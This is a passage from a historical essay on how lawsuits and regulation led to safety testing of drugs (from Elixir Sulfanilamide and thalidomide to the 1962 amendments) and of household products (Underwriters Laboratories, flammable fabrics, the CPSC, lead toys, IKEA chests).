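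Winchester argued that he owed the Thomases nothing because he had sold them nothing. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict against him. Chief Judge Ruggles accepted that someone who builds a bad wagon is not liable to a stranger who later hires it, because careless wagon-building does not put human life in imminent danger. But he reasoned that selling poison as medicine does, and that the victim was likely to be a patient rather than the dealer who bought the jar. One judge agreed only because a statute already made it a crime to sell belladonna without a poison label.

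The fault was a mix-up between the two extracts. They have a similar colour, smell and taste, but someone who knew them well could tell them apart by examining them carefully. Winchester could have prevented the injury by checking his stock, much as Buick could have checked its wheels.

It was harder to sue successfully over a drug that was correctly made and labelled but dangerous in itself. A patient had to prove that the drug, rather than her illness, had harmed her, and that a careful maker would have known of the danger. Without controlled trials, both were often impossible to prove. The seller of a drug that did not work ran even less risk, because if a patient died of an untreated disease, a court could not trace the death to the drug. Some harms also took years to appear, as with the hormone DES, which injured the daughters of women who took it. In the model from the first section,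 q was fairly high for mix-ups and close to zero for most of the questions that drug trials now answer.

Liability also discouraged doctors from running trials. Junod, a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that American courts long treated medical experiments as malpractice. Doctors had to keep to accepted methods, even though many of those methods had no scientific basis. But in 1935 Michigan's highest court accepted that medicine needs "a certain amount of experimentation", as long as the patient consents and the treatment does not depart too far from normal practice. Junod believes that experiments gained a firm place in medicine only after courts had changed their minds.

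### The doctors' seal and the 1906 Act

By 1900, patent medicines, which had patents or trademarks only on their labels and bottles, made up 72% of American drug sales. The American Medical Association (AMA) campaigned for the federal government to evaluate new medicines. When that failed, the AMA set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Manufacturers paid the council a fee to examine their drugs. The AMA's laboratory checked what was in them, and the council then considered whether they were safe and whether the advertising exaggerated their benefits. Drugs that passed could carry the AMA's seal, and only those drugs could be advertised in its journal.

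The council regularly and independently checked new drugs 33 years before any federal law required evidence of safety. Companies took part because they wanted to reach doctors, and the council's published verdicts gave doctors information they could not easily get elsewhere. But the council could not require clinical trials and could not afford to run them, so it relied on the opinions of eminent specialists.

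The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require tests either. It banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, and required labels to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol. Many manufacturers stopped using these ingredients once they had to name them. The Act was much weaker against false claims of a cure. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a drug's identity or ingredients but not about what it could cure. In response, Congress banned false claims about cures in 1912, but only if the seller intended to defraud.

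A diabetes remedy called Banbar showed how hard intent was to prove. It contained milk sugar and a plant called horsetail, and some diabetics took it instead of insulin. When the FDA prosecuted in the 1930s, the maker produced letters from grateful customers. Officials matched some of the letters with the writers' death certificates, which gave diabetes as the cause. The court still found that the maker had not meant to deceive anyone, and Banbar stayed on sale.

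### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. Massengill's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but did not test whether it was poisonous, and in September the company began shipping it across the country.

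Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) counts 105 deaths, and many of the dead were children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

Selling an untested poison as medicine did not break federal law. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. Dr Massengill, the company's owner, said that he and his chemists could not have foreseen the deaths and were not responsible for them.

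Massengill was nevertheless open to lawsuits, as Time pointed out that November. By December he had begun to settle them, and Time reported that the largest payment so far was $2,000. By October 1938, when he pleaded guilty to mislabelling and accepted a fine of $16,800, families had collected more than $150,000, according to Time's *Medicine*. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* puts the eventual civil damages at more than half a million dollars. That was about $5,000 a death, but it was far more than the fine and exceeded the $300,000 in assets that Time had attributed to the business.

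The model set out earlier implies that the company would have run the test, because feeding the mixture to a few animals would have cost little, the victims were easy to identify, and their families could sue. But Watkins apparently did not know that the solvent was poisonous. One careless company also doesn't show how the whole industry behaved. A federal agent in Bristol told the head of the FDA that the most amazing thing about Massengill was its total lack of testing facilities, so the agent presumably expected a drug maker to have some. Liability and concern for reputation may well have led other companies to check whether their drugs were poisonous.

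### The 1938 Act

Congress had been considering a new food and drug law since 1933. The Elixir deaths revived the stalled bill, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Congress had added, with little debate, a requirement that companies send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The families' lawsuits played no obvious part in the argument for this change. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, cited the weakness of his own powers and earlier deaths and injuries caused by other untested drugs.

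Under the 1938 Act, a company submitted a New Drug Application that described the drug's ingredients, manufacture and labelling and reported any studies in patients. It had to include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show that the drug was safe. The FDA then had 60 days, extendable to 180, to object. If it did nothing, the company could start selling the drug. The Act did not say which tests were adequate or require companies to test a drug on animals before people, although the FDA could ask for animal studies.

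Companies did not have to prove that a drug worked. The FDA partly got around this by classing ineffective drugs for serious diseases, such as cancer, as unsafe. It made less use of its power over experimental drugs. A company could send doctors a drug that the FDA had not yet cleared, provided they were qualified to investigate it, and the agency did not regulate those investigations until the early 1960s.

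The 1938 Act required evidence of safety but not controlled trials. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that companies often submitted reports from local physicians. A company doctor would hand out samples, and one of the physicians would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and "they all got along fine".

### Controlled trials before 1962

Researchers outside the drug industry developed better ways to test treatments. In the 1740s the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The British navy did not issue citrus to its ships until 1795. From the 1920s American researchers organised "cooperative investigations", in which doctors evaluated a treatment in hundreds of patients by a common standard, so that the result did not depend on one doctor's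 impressions.

The best-known advance came from a shortage of the antibiotic streptomycin. After the Second World War, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had to test it against tuberculosis, but Britain could not afford enough for everyone. Hill and his colleagues therefore chose at random who would receive it. Doctors tend to choose their healthier patients for a new treatment, which makes the treatment look better than it is, and random selection removes that bias. The patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug, because the researchers did not want to give anyone dummy injections. The results, published in 1948, still showed a clear benefit. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and gave it more freely, but their trials were less conclusive.

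Hill, Harry Gold of Cornell and others then set out general rules for trials. Researchers should choose patients by fixed criteria, divide them at random, give doses on a fixed schedule and, where possible, keep both patients and doctors from knowing who had received the drug. FDA scientists had published advice on trial design in 1944, but described it as a pattern, not a regulation. The largest trial of the period tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1954. A charity, now called March of Dimes, paid for it, and hundreds of thousands of American children received either the vaccine or a dummy injection.

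Researchers, charities and public bodies had worked out how to run a modern drug trial years before thalidomide, without a statute or a lawsuit to make them. But these methods were far from universal. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. The AMA was meanwhile giving up its own checks. It ended the seal programme in 1955, which opened its journals to many more advertisers.

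### An inquiry into prices

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. Companies defended their prices by citing the cost of research, including clinical trials. Goodrich later said that they had "stepped right into the bear trap", since anyone who had read their applications knew how poor much of that research was. Louis Lasagna, an expert on testing drugs in people, told the senators that properly controlled comparisons between drugs were almost impossible to find. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that most research ends in failure, but complained that companies "market so many of their failures".

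Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that covered patents and prices and gave the FDA more control over drug research. The industry and the AMA opposed it, many medical researchers disliked it, and the White House did not support it.

By then the FDA was dealing with thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the sedative in 1956, according to FDA historian John Swann in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. An overdose seemed almost impossible, and some doctors gave the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company, part of Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon.

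The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA about a month earlier. She thought the clinical evidence read more like testimonials than science and wanted data on long-term use, so she returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that thalidomide could cause painful nerve damage. During the Second World War she had studied drugs that cross the placenta, and she now asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superior, who supported her.

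Late in 1961, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. Grünenthal took the drug off the German market, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew its application to sell it in the United States. Estimates of the number of babies harmed worldwide range from 7,000 to 12,000.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first objected. The 1938 Act gave her the power to wait for better evidence, and her own research had taught her what to ask for. A different reviewer might have let thalidomide through. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* records that Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who investigated the births in Europe, believed the US system would have approved it. More of the usual animal tests might not have helped, because some of the species researchers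 had used do not suffer these birth defects.

Many Americans took thalidomide anyway. Merrell had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave them to some 20,000 patients. The company described this as testing, and FDA officials had assumed it involved a few dozen investigators. Doctors did not have to keep records or follow up their patients, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. Tantibanchachai counts at least 207 pregnant women among the patients, while Swann reports more than 600. Seventeen American babies were born with defects linked to thalidomide. In about seven cases the parents had obtained the drug abroad, and in the other ten or so it came from Merrell's distribution.

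The press paid little attention to thalidomide until the staff of Kefauver, whose bill was struggling, told the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. The newspaper put her story on its front page in July 1962. In August President Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have the drug at home. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously, and Kennedy signed them on 10 October.

### What changed in 1962

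The amendments required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims. This is a fairly low legal standard, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Industry negotiators apparently did not see how much work this would require, while a government lawyer immediately saw that the word "adequate" gave the FDA great power.

The requirement to prove that a drug works came out of Kefauver's hearings, but it got the votes to pass because of the thalidomide disaster. It didn't address the problem with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Other provisions did respond to the disaster, by requiring doctors testing a drug to supervise its use themselves and to get patients' informed consent.

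The FDA also proposed new rules under the old Act in August 1962 and completed them in 1963. They required a company to test a drug on animals first and send the FDA the results with its plan for human trials. The rules divided those trials into phases. In current practice, the first phase usually looks for side effects and safe doses in 20 to 80 people. The second tests whether the drug works in up to a few hundred patients, under controlled conditions. The third gathers fuller evidence of benefits and risks from several hundred to several thousand. The company applies to sell the drug only after these phases.

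A company could also no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had failed to object within its 180-day review period. The agency gained more power to withdraw drugs already on sale. Critics said the new requirements raised costs and held back useful medicines. Tantibanchachai reports that approvals of new single drugs fell from an average of 46 a year before the amendments to 16 a year in the following decade. These figures do not measure how many of the missing drugs would have been useful.

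### The review of older drugs

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. In 1966 the agency asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review these drugs. Thirty expert panels rated the makers' claims on a scale from effective to ineffective.

Removing the ineffective drugs was harder. Upjohn went to court to keep Panalba, a combination drug, on the market, and the FDA faced a possible formal hearing for every product it wanted to withdraw. Herbert Ley, a senior FDA official who became commissioner, responded with rules on what counted as evidence. The agency published them in September 1969 and again in May 1970.

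These rules finally defined an adequate and well-controlled study. It had to compare the drug with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or, in some cases, records of earlier patients. A company that wanted a hearing to save an old drug had to offer positive results from at least two acceptable studies. The courts upheld this approach. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings and granted none, because it had not found enough evidence in any of them. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations from the market.

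It also showed how companies had tested drugs before 1962. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written plan, and almost none had a plan for analysing the results. Temple had an interest in defending his agency's standards, but companies with valuable products at stake could not produce better studies. For 24 years they had faced both lawsuits and a duty to show safety, but well-designed trials became systematic only after the 1962 amendments and the 1970 rules.

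### When the damages came

Elixir Sulfanilamide was unusual in that the first victims' families received money before Congress acted. In later disasters the rules generally changed first.

In April 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California company, sold batches of the new polio vaccine that contained live virus. The vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Vaccine makers had needed a federal licence since 1902, and the government already required safety tests for the polio vaccine. Officials suspended the vaccination programme in May and tightened the tests within weeks. In 1958 the jury in the leading lawsuit, *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories*, found that Cutter had not been negligent but had broken an implied warranty that its vaccine was safe. A California appeal court upheld the award of damages in 1960, the year of *Henningsen*. The ruling came too late to explain the tighter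 tests, but it showed vaccine makers that they could have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, which became important in later suits over whooping cough vaccine.

The next large group of lawsuits concerned MER/29, a cholesterol drug from Merrell, the company that wanted to sell thalidomide. Merrell had tested it on rats, dogs, monkeys and people before applying to the FDA in July 1959, but the application contained false results. It reported that four of eight rats had died in one study, when all eight had, and gave invented weights and blood test results for dead rats as if they were alive. The FDA let the drug onto the market. Spiro, Witcher and colleagues estimate in *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations*, a survey for the federal courts, that about 400,000 people took it and at least 5,000 suffered harm, including cataracts, baldness and severe skin disease.

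More than 1,500 victims sued. Merrell won the first three trials but did worse in the later ones, and settled most of the remaining suits. In *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc*, a California jury awarded one man $175,000 for his injuries and $500,000 in punitive damages, which the courts reduced to $250,000. Spiro and colleagues describe these as the first punitive damages in a product liability case. They put Merrell's total cost at more than $200 million, though they warn their figures are rough. The criminal fine for deceiving the FDA was $80,000.

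MER/29 is the best evidence in this history that liability could add something to regulation. The FDA had relied on the company's data, and the damages punished the deception far more severely than the criminal courts did. But the suits came too late to influence the 1962 amendments. Appeals were still going on in April 1967, when the Second Circuit ruled on a cataract claim in *Roginsky v. Richardson-Merrell, Inc*. Merrell also produced much of the evidence against itself because the 1938 Act made it submit test results, and without that duty victims would have had fewer false statements to show a jury.

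Spiro and colleagues count only thirteen American suits over thalidomide, all of which were settled. In one, a jury awarded $2.75 million, but the judge ordered a reduction and the parties settled for $600,000.

### Britain and Germany

Britain had no general requirement to test drugs before sale when the Distillers Company sold thalidomide there between 1958 and 1961. Users of a product had been able to sue a careless manufacturer since *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 House of Lords ruling. After the thalidomide disaster, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. From 1964 companies voluntarily submitted test results to it and agreed not to sell a drug without its approval. The Medicines Act of 1968 replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences, which began in 1971.

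British families started suing Distillers in 1962. The first settlement, in February 1968, covered 62 children and gave them 40% of what they would have received if they had won outright. Most of the others waited until 1973, when Distillers agreed to provide about £20 million after a newspaper campaign and pressure from its shareholders. No English court ever decided whether the company had been negligent. Fleming (1988), a law professor, thought judging claims one by one was a poor way to deal with disasters on this scale. The voluntary committee was already at work four years before any British family received damages, and the government had announced its plan for compulsory licences before the first settlement.

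West Germany passed its first general medicines law in 1961, a few months before Lenz's warning. It made companies register their drugs but not prove them safe. An amendment in 1964 required reports of laboratory and clinical tests. In 1970, during a criminal trial of its managers and scientists, Grünenthal agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks. An Act of 1976, which took effect in 1978, required full proof of safety and effectiveness. The same Act made drug companies strictly liable for serious harm from their products.

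## How did household products come to be tested?

Independent testing of electrical goods and fire equipment began in the 1890s because fire insurers wanted the results. No law or court ruling prompted it. Most other household products had no such sponsor. Congress regulated a few of them one at a time, usually after children had died, and set up a general product safety agency in 1972. In 2008 Congress required independent testing of children's products. American law still does not generally require household goods to pass a safety test before sale.

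### Fire insurers and their laboratory

The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had miles of electrical wiring in buildings faced with plaster and jute. Fire insurers remembered the fire of 1871, which had destroyed much of the city, and in 1892 they considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), they sent for William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers. Merrill had already urged his employers to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but they had turned him down.

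Merrill found backers in Chicago among the insurers and some equipment makers, and in 1894 he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station. Its first report was on an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that it was fireproof but absorbed moisture and was no use as an insulator. In 1895 he and his small team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), listed products that insurers could accept. A manufacturer applied with a description of the product and samples. Engineers tested these under the conditions they might meet in use, including extreme ones, to find the point at which they failed. In 1916 testing took a month on average. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance men, reviewed the findings, and UL sent favourable reports to the insurance organisations that subscribed to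 its bulletins. About half the products passed. The manufacturer paid whether or not the product passed, and could often win approval after a failure by making small changes and reapplying.

A factory might submit a good sample and then make the product differently, so UL began to label individual products and inspect the factories that made them. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company profile, dates the first label, for a fire extinguisher, to 1905. By 1923 UL was issuing about 50 million labels a month. UL was systematically testing designs and regularly checking production decades before carmakers or drug companies did anything comparable.

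Fire insurers cared about faulty switches because a fire policy pays the owner when a building burns, whether or not anyone was to blame. The insurer lost money whenever bad equipment started a fire in a building it covered, and it could charge more, or refuse cover, if the owner used equipment that UL had not listed. Liability insurance for the switch's maker would have paid only if a victim sued the maker and won, which was unlikely in 1894 because the privity rule still blocked most such suits. In the first section's model, q was low, but this hardly mattered to fire insurers because they bore much of the expected harm themselves.

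Boiler insurance had worked in a similar way since 1866, when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers and inspecting them regularly. Boilers were large and dangerous enough to justify inspecting each one in use. Nobody could inspect every lamp socket that way, so UL tested the design and then monitored the factory.

Insurers had a financial interest only in the hazards their policies covered. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) acknowledges that its early work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, where it slowed fires but later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. Fire insurers did not pay for lung disease. UL also worked on other hazards, such as lift accidents, but it had no comparable group of backers with a direct financial interest in preventing cut fingers or poisoned toddlers.

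Lawsuits appear in UL's early history mainly as a concern of its funder, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. One of the board's officials wanted to keep it from becoming a party to "suits and controversies" over products such as wire and hose. Merrill also wanted UL to be independent of the insurers. UL and the board separated financially in 1917, and from then on UL's funding came from fees paid by the manufacturers whose products it tested.

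### Flammable clothes

No insurer stepped in for clothing. In the mid-1940s, according to KERA News, several children were severely burned, and some died, when their rayon "Gene Autry" cowboy suits caught fire. One boy was burned in September 1944, and in 1950 Judge McGohey was still ruling on whether the boy's lawsuit against the makers and sellers should go to trial. *The Flammable Fabrics Act and Strict Liability in Tort* (Campbell and Vargo, 1976) cites two other early cases, one about a seven-year-old who burned to death in a cowboy suit and one about an "exploding" dress, which its maker had stiffened with a substance also used in gunpowder.

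Clothing companies had faced lawsuits over burns for almost a decade when a new danger appeared, brushed rayon sweaters that burst into flames. A quick test with a match would have exposed the problem. As with Massengill's elixir, the threat of damages did not make every company run even a cheap test for an obvious hazard.

Congress passed the Flammable Fabrics Act in June 1953. It banned clothing that burned too fast in a test from an existing commercial standard. A technician mounted a strip of fabric two inches by six, applied a flame and timed how long the fire took to spread. Fabric that burned in less than four seconds was unfit for clothing. The textile chemists' and retailers' associations had developed the standard with advice from the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In 1954 Congress lowered the limit to 3.5 seconds because the four-second limit would have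 banned 250 million yards of sheer material. Campbell and Vargo conclude that the law in effect covered only the torch sweaters.

The test was an odd fit even for those sweaters, because technicians had to wash and dry-clean the fabric first, whereas the sweaters that caught fire had never been laundered. The law did not apply to blankets, so companies could keep selling the same brushed rayon as bedding. It also did not require manufacturers to test each new fabric before sale, so the Federal Trade Commission, which enforced the Act, mostly had to look for dangerous fabrics already in the shops.

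In 1967 Congress extended the Act to furnishings and let the Secretary of Commerce write new standards. The first, for carpets, appeared in 1970. The National Bureau of Standards' *Flame Resistant Textile Standards in the United States of America* describes the test. Technicians dried eight samples in an oven and burned a small tablet on each, to imitate a dropped match or an ember from a fireplace. A carpet failed if the fire spread more than three inches on at least three samples. Small rugs that failed could still be sold with a warning label, since a burning small rug is less likely than a burning carpet to set fire to the furniture.

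The bureau wanted a stricter test for children's nightclothes, because very young children cannot learn to avoid fire. A proposal of November 1970 called for holding a burner to hanging strips of fabric, both new and after 50 washes. For mattresses, the bureau's researchers were working on a test with lit cigarettes. Experiments with bed fires had produced lethal levels of heat, gases or oxygen loss in 21 of 22 trials. Standards for children's sleepwear and mattresses followed in 1971 and 1972.

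It is hard to tell how many lives the early law saved. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare estimated in 1972 that burns involving flammable fabrics still killed 3,000 to 5,000 people a year, with no significant change from its earlier reports. Another federal count, published in 1975, put deaths from burning clothes at 517 a year. The larger estimate presumably included many fires that began in beds and furniture. But the 1953 test was so lenient that it probably prevented few deaths beyond those the worst fabrics would have caused.

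Because the federal standard was weak, courts still had to decide whether fabrics that met it were defective. Textile companies argued that a fabric that passed the federal test could not be legally defective, but a federal appeals court rejected that defence in 1973. Campbell and Vargo agree with the court, arguing that a standard shaped by industry may fall well short of what a maker could do. As with carmakers after *Larsen*, textile companies could comply with the rules and still have to pay damages for burns.

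### Refrigerator doors

Older refrigerators had latches that opened only from the outside. Children climbed into discarded ones while playing and suffocated when the door closed behind them. Manufacturers had little to fear from lawsuits because the refrigerators had worked as intended for years, and the immediate blame seemed to lie with whoever had left them in a yard or dump.

Congress responded in August 1956 with the Refrigerator Safety Act, which required that a child be able to open the door from inside. The rules applied to refrigerators made from 30 October 1958. In the test set by the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), a push of 15 pounds must be enough to open the door at three points near the latch edge, at the top, middle and bottom of the compartment. Manufacturers usually met the requirement with magnetic latches, according to the *Refrigerator Safety Act* page of the Consumer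 Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which now enforces the law.

This law was much better than the fabrics law. It dealt with one well-understood danger, the test closely matched what a trapped child would do, and the solution was cheap. But it could not change the refrigerators people already owned, and in 1984 the CPSC was still warning parents about models made before 1958.

### The National Commission's verdict on lawsuits

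By the late 1960s federal law covered a few scattered household dangers. In 1967 Congress authorised a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to examine the rest, and President Johnson appointed its members in March 1968. *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), the record of a Senate Committee on Commerce hearing that June, reprints the commission's main findings. The commission found that each year incidents connected with consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000.

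Those numbers do not measure how many people defective products hurt. Hugh Ray, a member of the commission who had run the testing laboratory of the retailer Sears, pointed out that falls made up about a third of all accidents, and that stairs, floors and doors ranked high among the items involved. The commission's examples are better evidence of dangerous design. Glass doors and panels injured about 150,000 people a year, and safety glass would have prevented most of those injuries. Rotary lawnmowers injured another 140,000. Some vaporizers for children's bedrooms heated water to about 180 degrees Fahrenheit and tipped over easily. One type of furniture polish caused fatal pneumonia in children who drank it, and its makers coloured it like a soft drink and sold it in bottles with ordinary screw caps.

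The commission found that only a few of the largest manufacturers had coherent safety engineering programmes. Many accepted "as an article of faith" that safety does not sell, the same belief that Ford's 1956 campaign had spread among carmakers. Industry committees wrote voluntary standards by consensus, so the least careful companies could keep them weak, and nobody could enforce them. Companies also worried that agreeing to remove a hazard might break antitrust law.

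The commission was kinder to independent laboratories such as UL. It said they gave consumers substantial protection, but it criticised their dependence on the goodwill of the manufacturers who paid them. Ray said that accidents caused by poor standards for electrical products were almost non-existent. Sidney Margolius, a newspaper columnist on the commission, replied that witnesses had described deaths from badly designed or made electrical goods. Ray's claim was too strong, but this dispute over how well private standards worked notably centred on the products that fire insurers had been testing since 1894.

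The commission wrote that the common law "puts no reliable restraint upon product hazards". Victims had to know that they could sue, and their injuries had to be serious enough to interest a lawyer working for a share of the damages. They then faced long delays and the cost of technical evidence. Some manufacturers found it cheaper to fight claims, even good ones, than to remove the danger. The commission's chairman, Arnold Elkind, told the senators that courts were compensating victims more often, but that companies seldom took preventive measures after losing a case.

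This is strong testimony, from people who had spent two years asking manufacturers what they did. But it came only seven years after *Greenman*, when many states had not yet adopted strict liability. The commission also still wanted lawsuits to play a role. It recommended strict liability in every state and triple damages for people injured by a deliberate breach of a federal safety standard.

Senator Norris Cotton asked why mechanical and electrical appliances, at least, should not need approval before sale, as drugs did. Elkind answered that the commission had rejected approval for a broad range of products because it would cost too much. Its report proposed a more selective system, in which a new agency would identify a hazard, give industry a chance to write an adequate standard, and impose one if industry failed. The agency could also require companies to have an independent laboratory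 test a particular type of product. For new kinds of product, the commission wanted the agency to be able to set testing procedures before anyone was hurt.

### The 1972 Act and the return to voluntary standards

Congress adopted most of this plan in the Consumer Product Safety Act of October 1972. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) opened in May 1973 and took over enforcing the laws on fabrics and refrigerators. It could set mandatory standards, ban products and order recalls. Makers of a product covered by a standard had to certify, based on tests, that it complied. Companies had to tell the CPSC immediately if they learned of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Congress allowed the agency to ask for advance notice of new kinds of product but gave it no general power to prescribe tests for them.

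The Act expressly preserved manufacturers' liability even when they met the CPSC's standards, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Truth About Torts*.

The CPSC was slow to issue standards. It was responsible for more than 10,000 kinds of product, and by mid-1977 it had issued three standards under the new Act, for swimming pool slides, architectural glass and matchbooks. In 1979 it issued a rule requiring lawnmower blades to stop within three seconds of the user letting go of the handle. The rule took effect in 1982, twelve years after the National Commission had counted the injuries.

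In August 1981 Congress made mandatory standards harder to issue. The CPSC now had to rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers were likely to follow it. Otherwise the agency had to show that a mandatory rule's benefits justified its costs and that a less burdensome rule would not be enough. Eleven years earlier, the National Commission had regarded voluntary standards as the main weakness of the old system. For most household goods, committees in which manufacturers had a large say again decided which tests to run, while the CPSC concentrated on recalls and on negotiating with industry, as it did over all-terrain vehicles.

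Companies had some reason to meet voluntary standards, since big retailers often insisted on them and an injured person could tell a jury that a product had failed one. But a company that ignored a voluntary standard broke no law, and usually nobody outside the company checked whether its products complied.

### Lead in toys

Toy recalls in 2007 showed that a mandatory standard could fail for lack of testing. Federal rules had restricted lead in toy paint since the 1970s. But in June the toy company RC2 recalled about 1.5 million wooden Thomas & Friends trains and accessories because of lead paint, and in August Mattel recalled almost a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States for the same reason. Factories in China had made the toys, and the importers, who were legally responsible for the paint, had not tested enough of what they received.

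Lawsuits were a poor way to deal with lead in toys. Lead can harm a child's developing brain without symptoms that a parent would notice, and the child may also have swallowed it in dust from old house paint or in drinking water. A family could rarely prove that a particular toy had caused the harm. Shavell expects q to be low in such cases.

Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in August 2008. The Act lowered the limits on lead, turned the industry's voluntary toy standard into law, and ordered the CPSC to write mandatory standards for cribs and other nursery products. It also required makers and importers of products for children aged 12 or under to have a CPSC-accepted laboratory test samples against every applicable children's safety rule before sale.

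For the first time, a large class of household goods had to pass tests by outside laboratories before sale. Small workshops complained that laboratory fees would ruin them, and the CPSC put off enforcing the lead-content test until the end of 2011. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that had troubled the National Commission in 1970. However, the CPSC can now withdraw its acceptance from a laboratory that gives in to pressure.

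### Chests of drawers

Lawsuits and regulation both addressed furniture that tips over, and the order of events shows roughly what each contributed. A chest of drawers can fall forward when a small child pulls out the drawers and climbs on them. The CPSC recorded nearly 200 child deaths in such accidents between 2000 and early 2022.

The industry had a voluntary standard for chests of drawers from 2000. A tester opened a drawer and hung a 50-pound weight on its front, to represent a five-year-old, and the chest had to stay upright. The test was easy to run, but it used an empty chest on a hard, level floor. In homes, chests are full of clothes and often stand on carpet, which tilts them forward, and children open several drawers at once.

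IKEA, the largest furniture retailer in the world, sold millions of chests that did not pass even this test. It told customers to attach them to the wall. In 2014, chests from its Malm range killed two American two-year-olds. In July 2015, IKEA and the CPSC offered free wall anchors for 27 million chests, but IKEA kept selling the chests without changing the design. A third child died in February 2016. That June, IKEA recalled 29 million chests, offered refunds and stopped selling the models that failed the standard.

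The three families sued, and in December 2016 IKEA settled with them for $50 million and promised that every chest it sold in the United States would meet the voluntary standard. In May 2017 a recalled Malm chest killed another two-year-old, whose parents said they had never heard of the recall. IKEA paid them $46 million in January 2020 and agreed to publicise the recall more widely.

The two settlements were very large for individual deaths, but they come to about $3.30 for each of the 29 million recalled chests. If a more stable design added more than that to the cost of each chest, damages alone would not have justified it, although refunds and bad publicity added to IKEA's costs. The suits did press IKEA to obey a standard that had existed for 16 years, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the CPSC, which was pressing for the recall at the same time. The suits did not improve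 the test, and IKEA's promise did not bind any other manufacturer.

Bereaved parents then turned to Congress, some after suing IKEA. The CPSC had begun work on a mandatory rule in 2017 and approved one in October 2022. In December Congress passed the STURDY Act, which called for tests that accounted for carpets, full drawers, several open drawers and the pull of a climbing child weighing up to 60 pounds. The Act let the CPSC adopt a voluntary standard if it met these conditions. Manufacturers, who had objected to the CPSC's own rule, agreed with consumer groups on a revised standard within weeks. The CPSC adopted it in April 2023, and it became compulsory for chests made on or after 1 September.

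The settlements therefore changed what IKEA sold within about three years of the first two deaths. The statute changed what every manufacturer had to test, but only nine years after those deaths. The lawsuits probably helped the statute pass, since they gave the parents money, publicity and a well-known company to point to. But the CPSC's engineers contributed at least as much by working out what a realistic test should measure.

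### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The CPSC's position has become less secure. The National Commission had wanted an independent agency whose members a president could remove only for good cause, and the 1972 Act created one with five seats. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed three commissioners appointed by President Biden. A federal judge reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. One of the two remaining commissioners left in August, and at the start of 2026 the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, was the only member.

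The administration's 2026 budget also proposed moving the CPSC's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress. The National Commission had warned in 1970 that product safety would lose out to other priorities inside a larger department. The dismissals left every testing requirement in place, and the agency had already planned closer checks on imports. Under a rule it issued in January 2025, most importers would have to file safety certificates electronically from July 2026, so that inspectors could check before a shipment entered the country whether it had the required tests.

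## How long did liability take, and what can three cases tell us?

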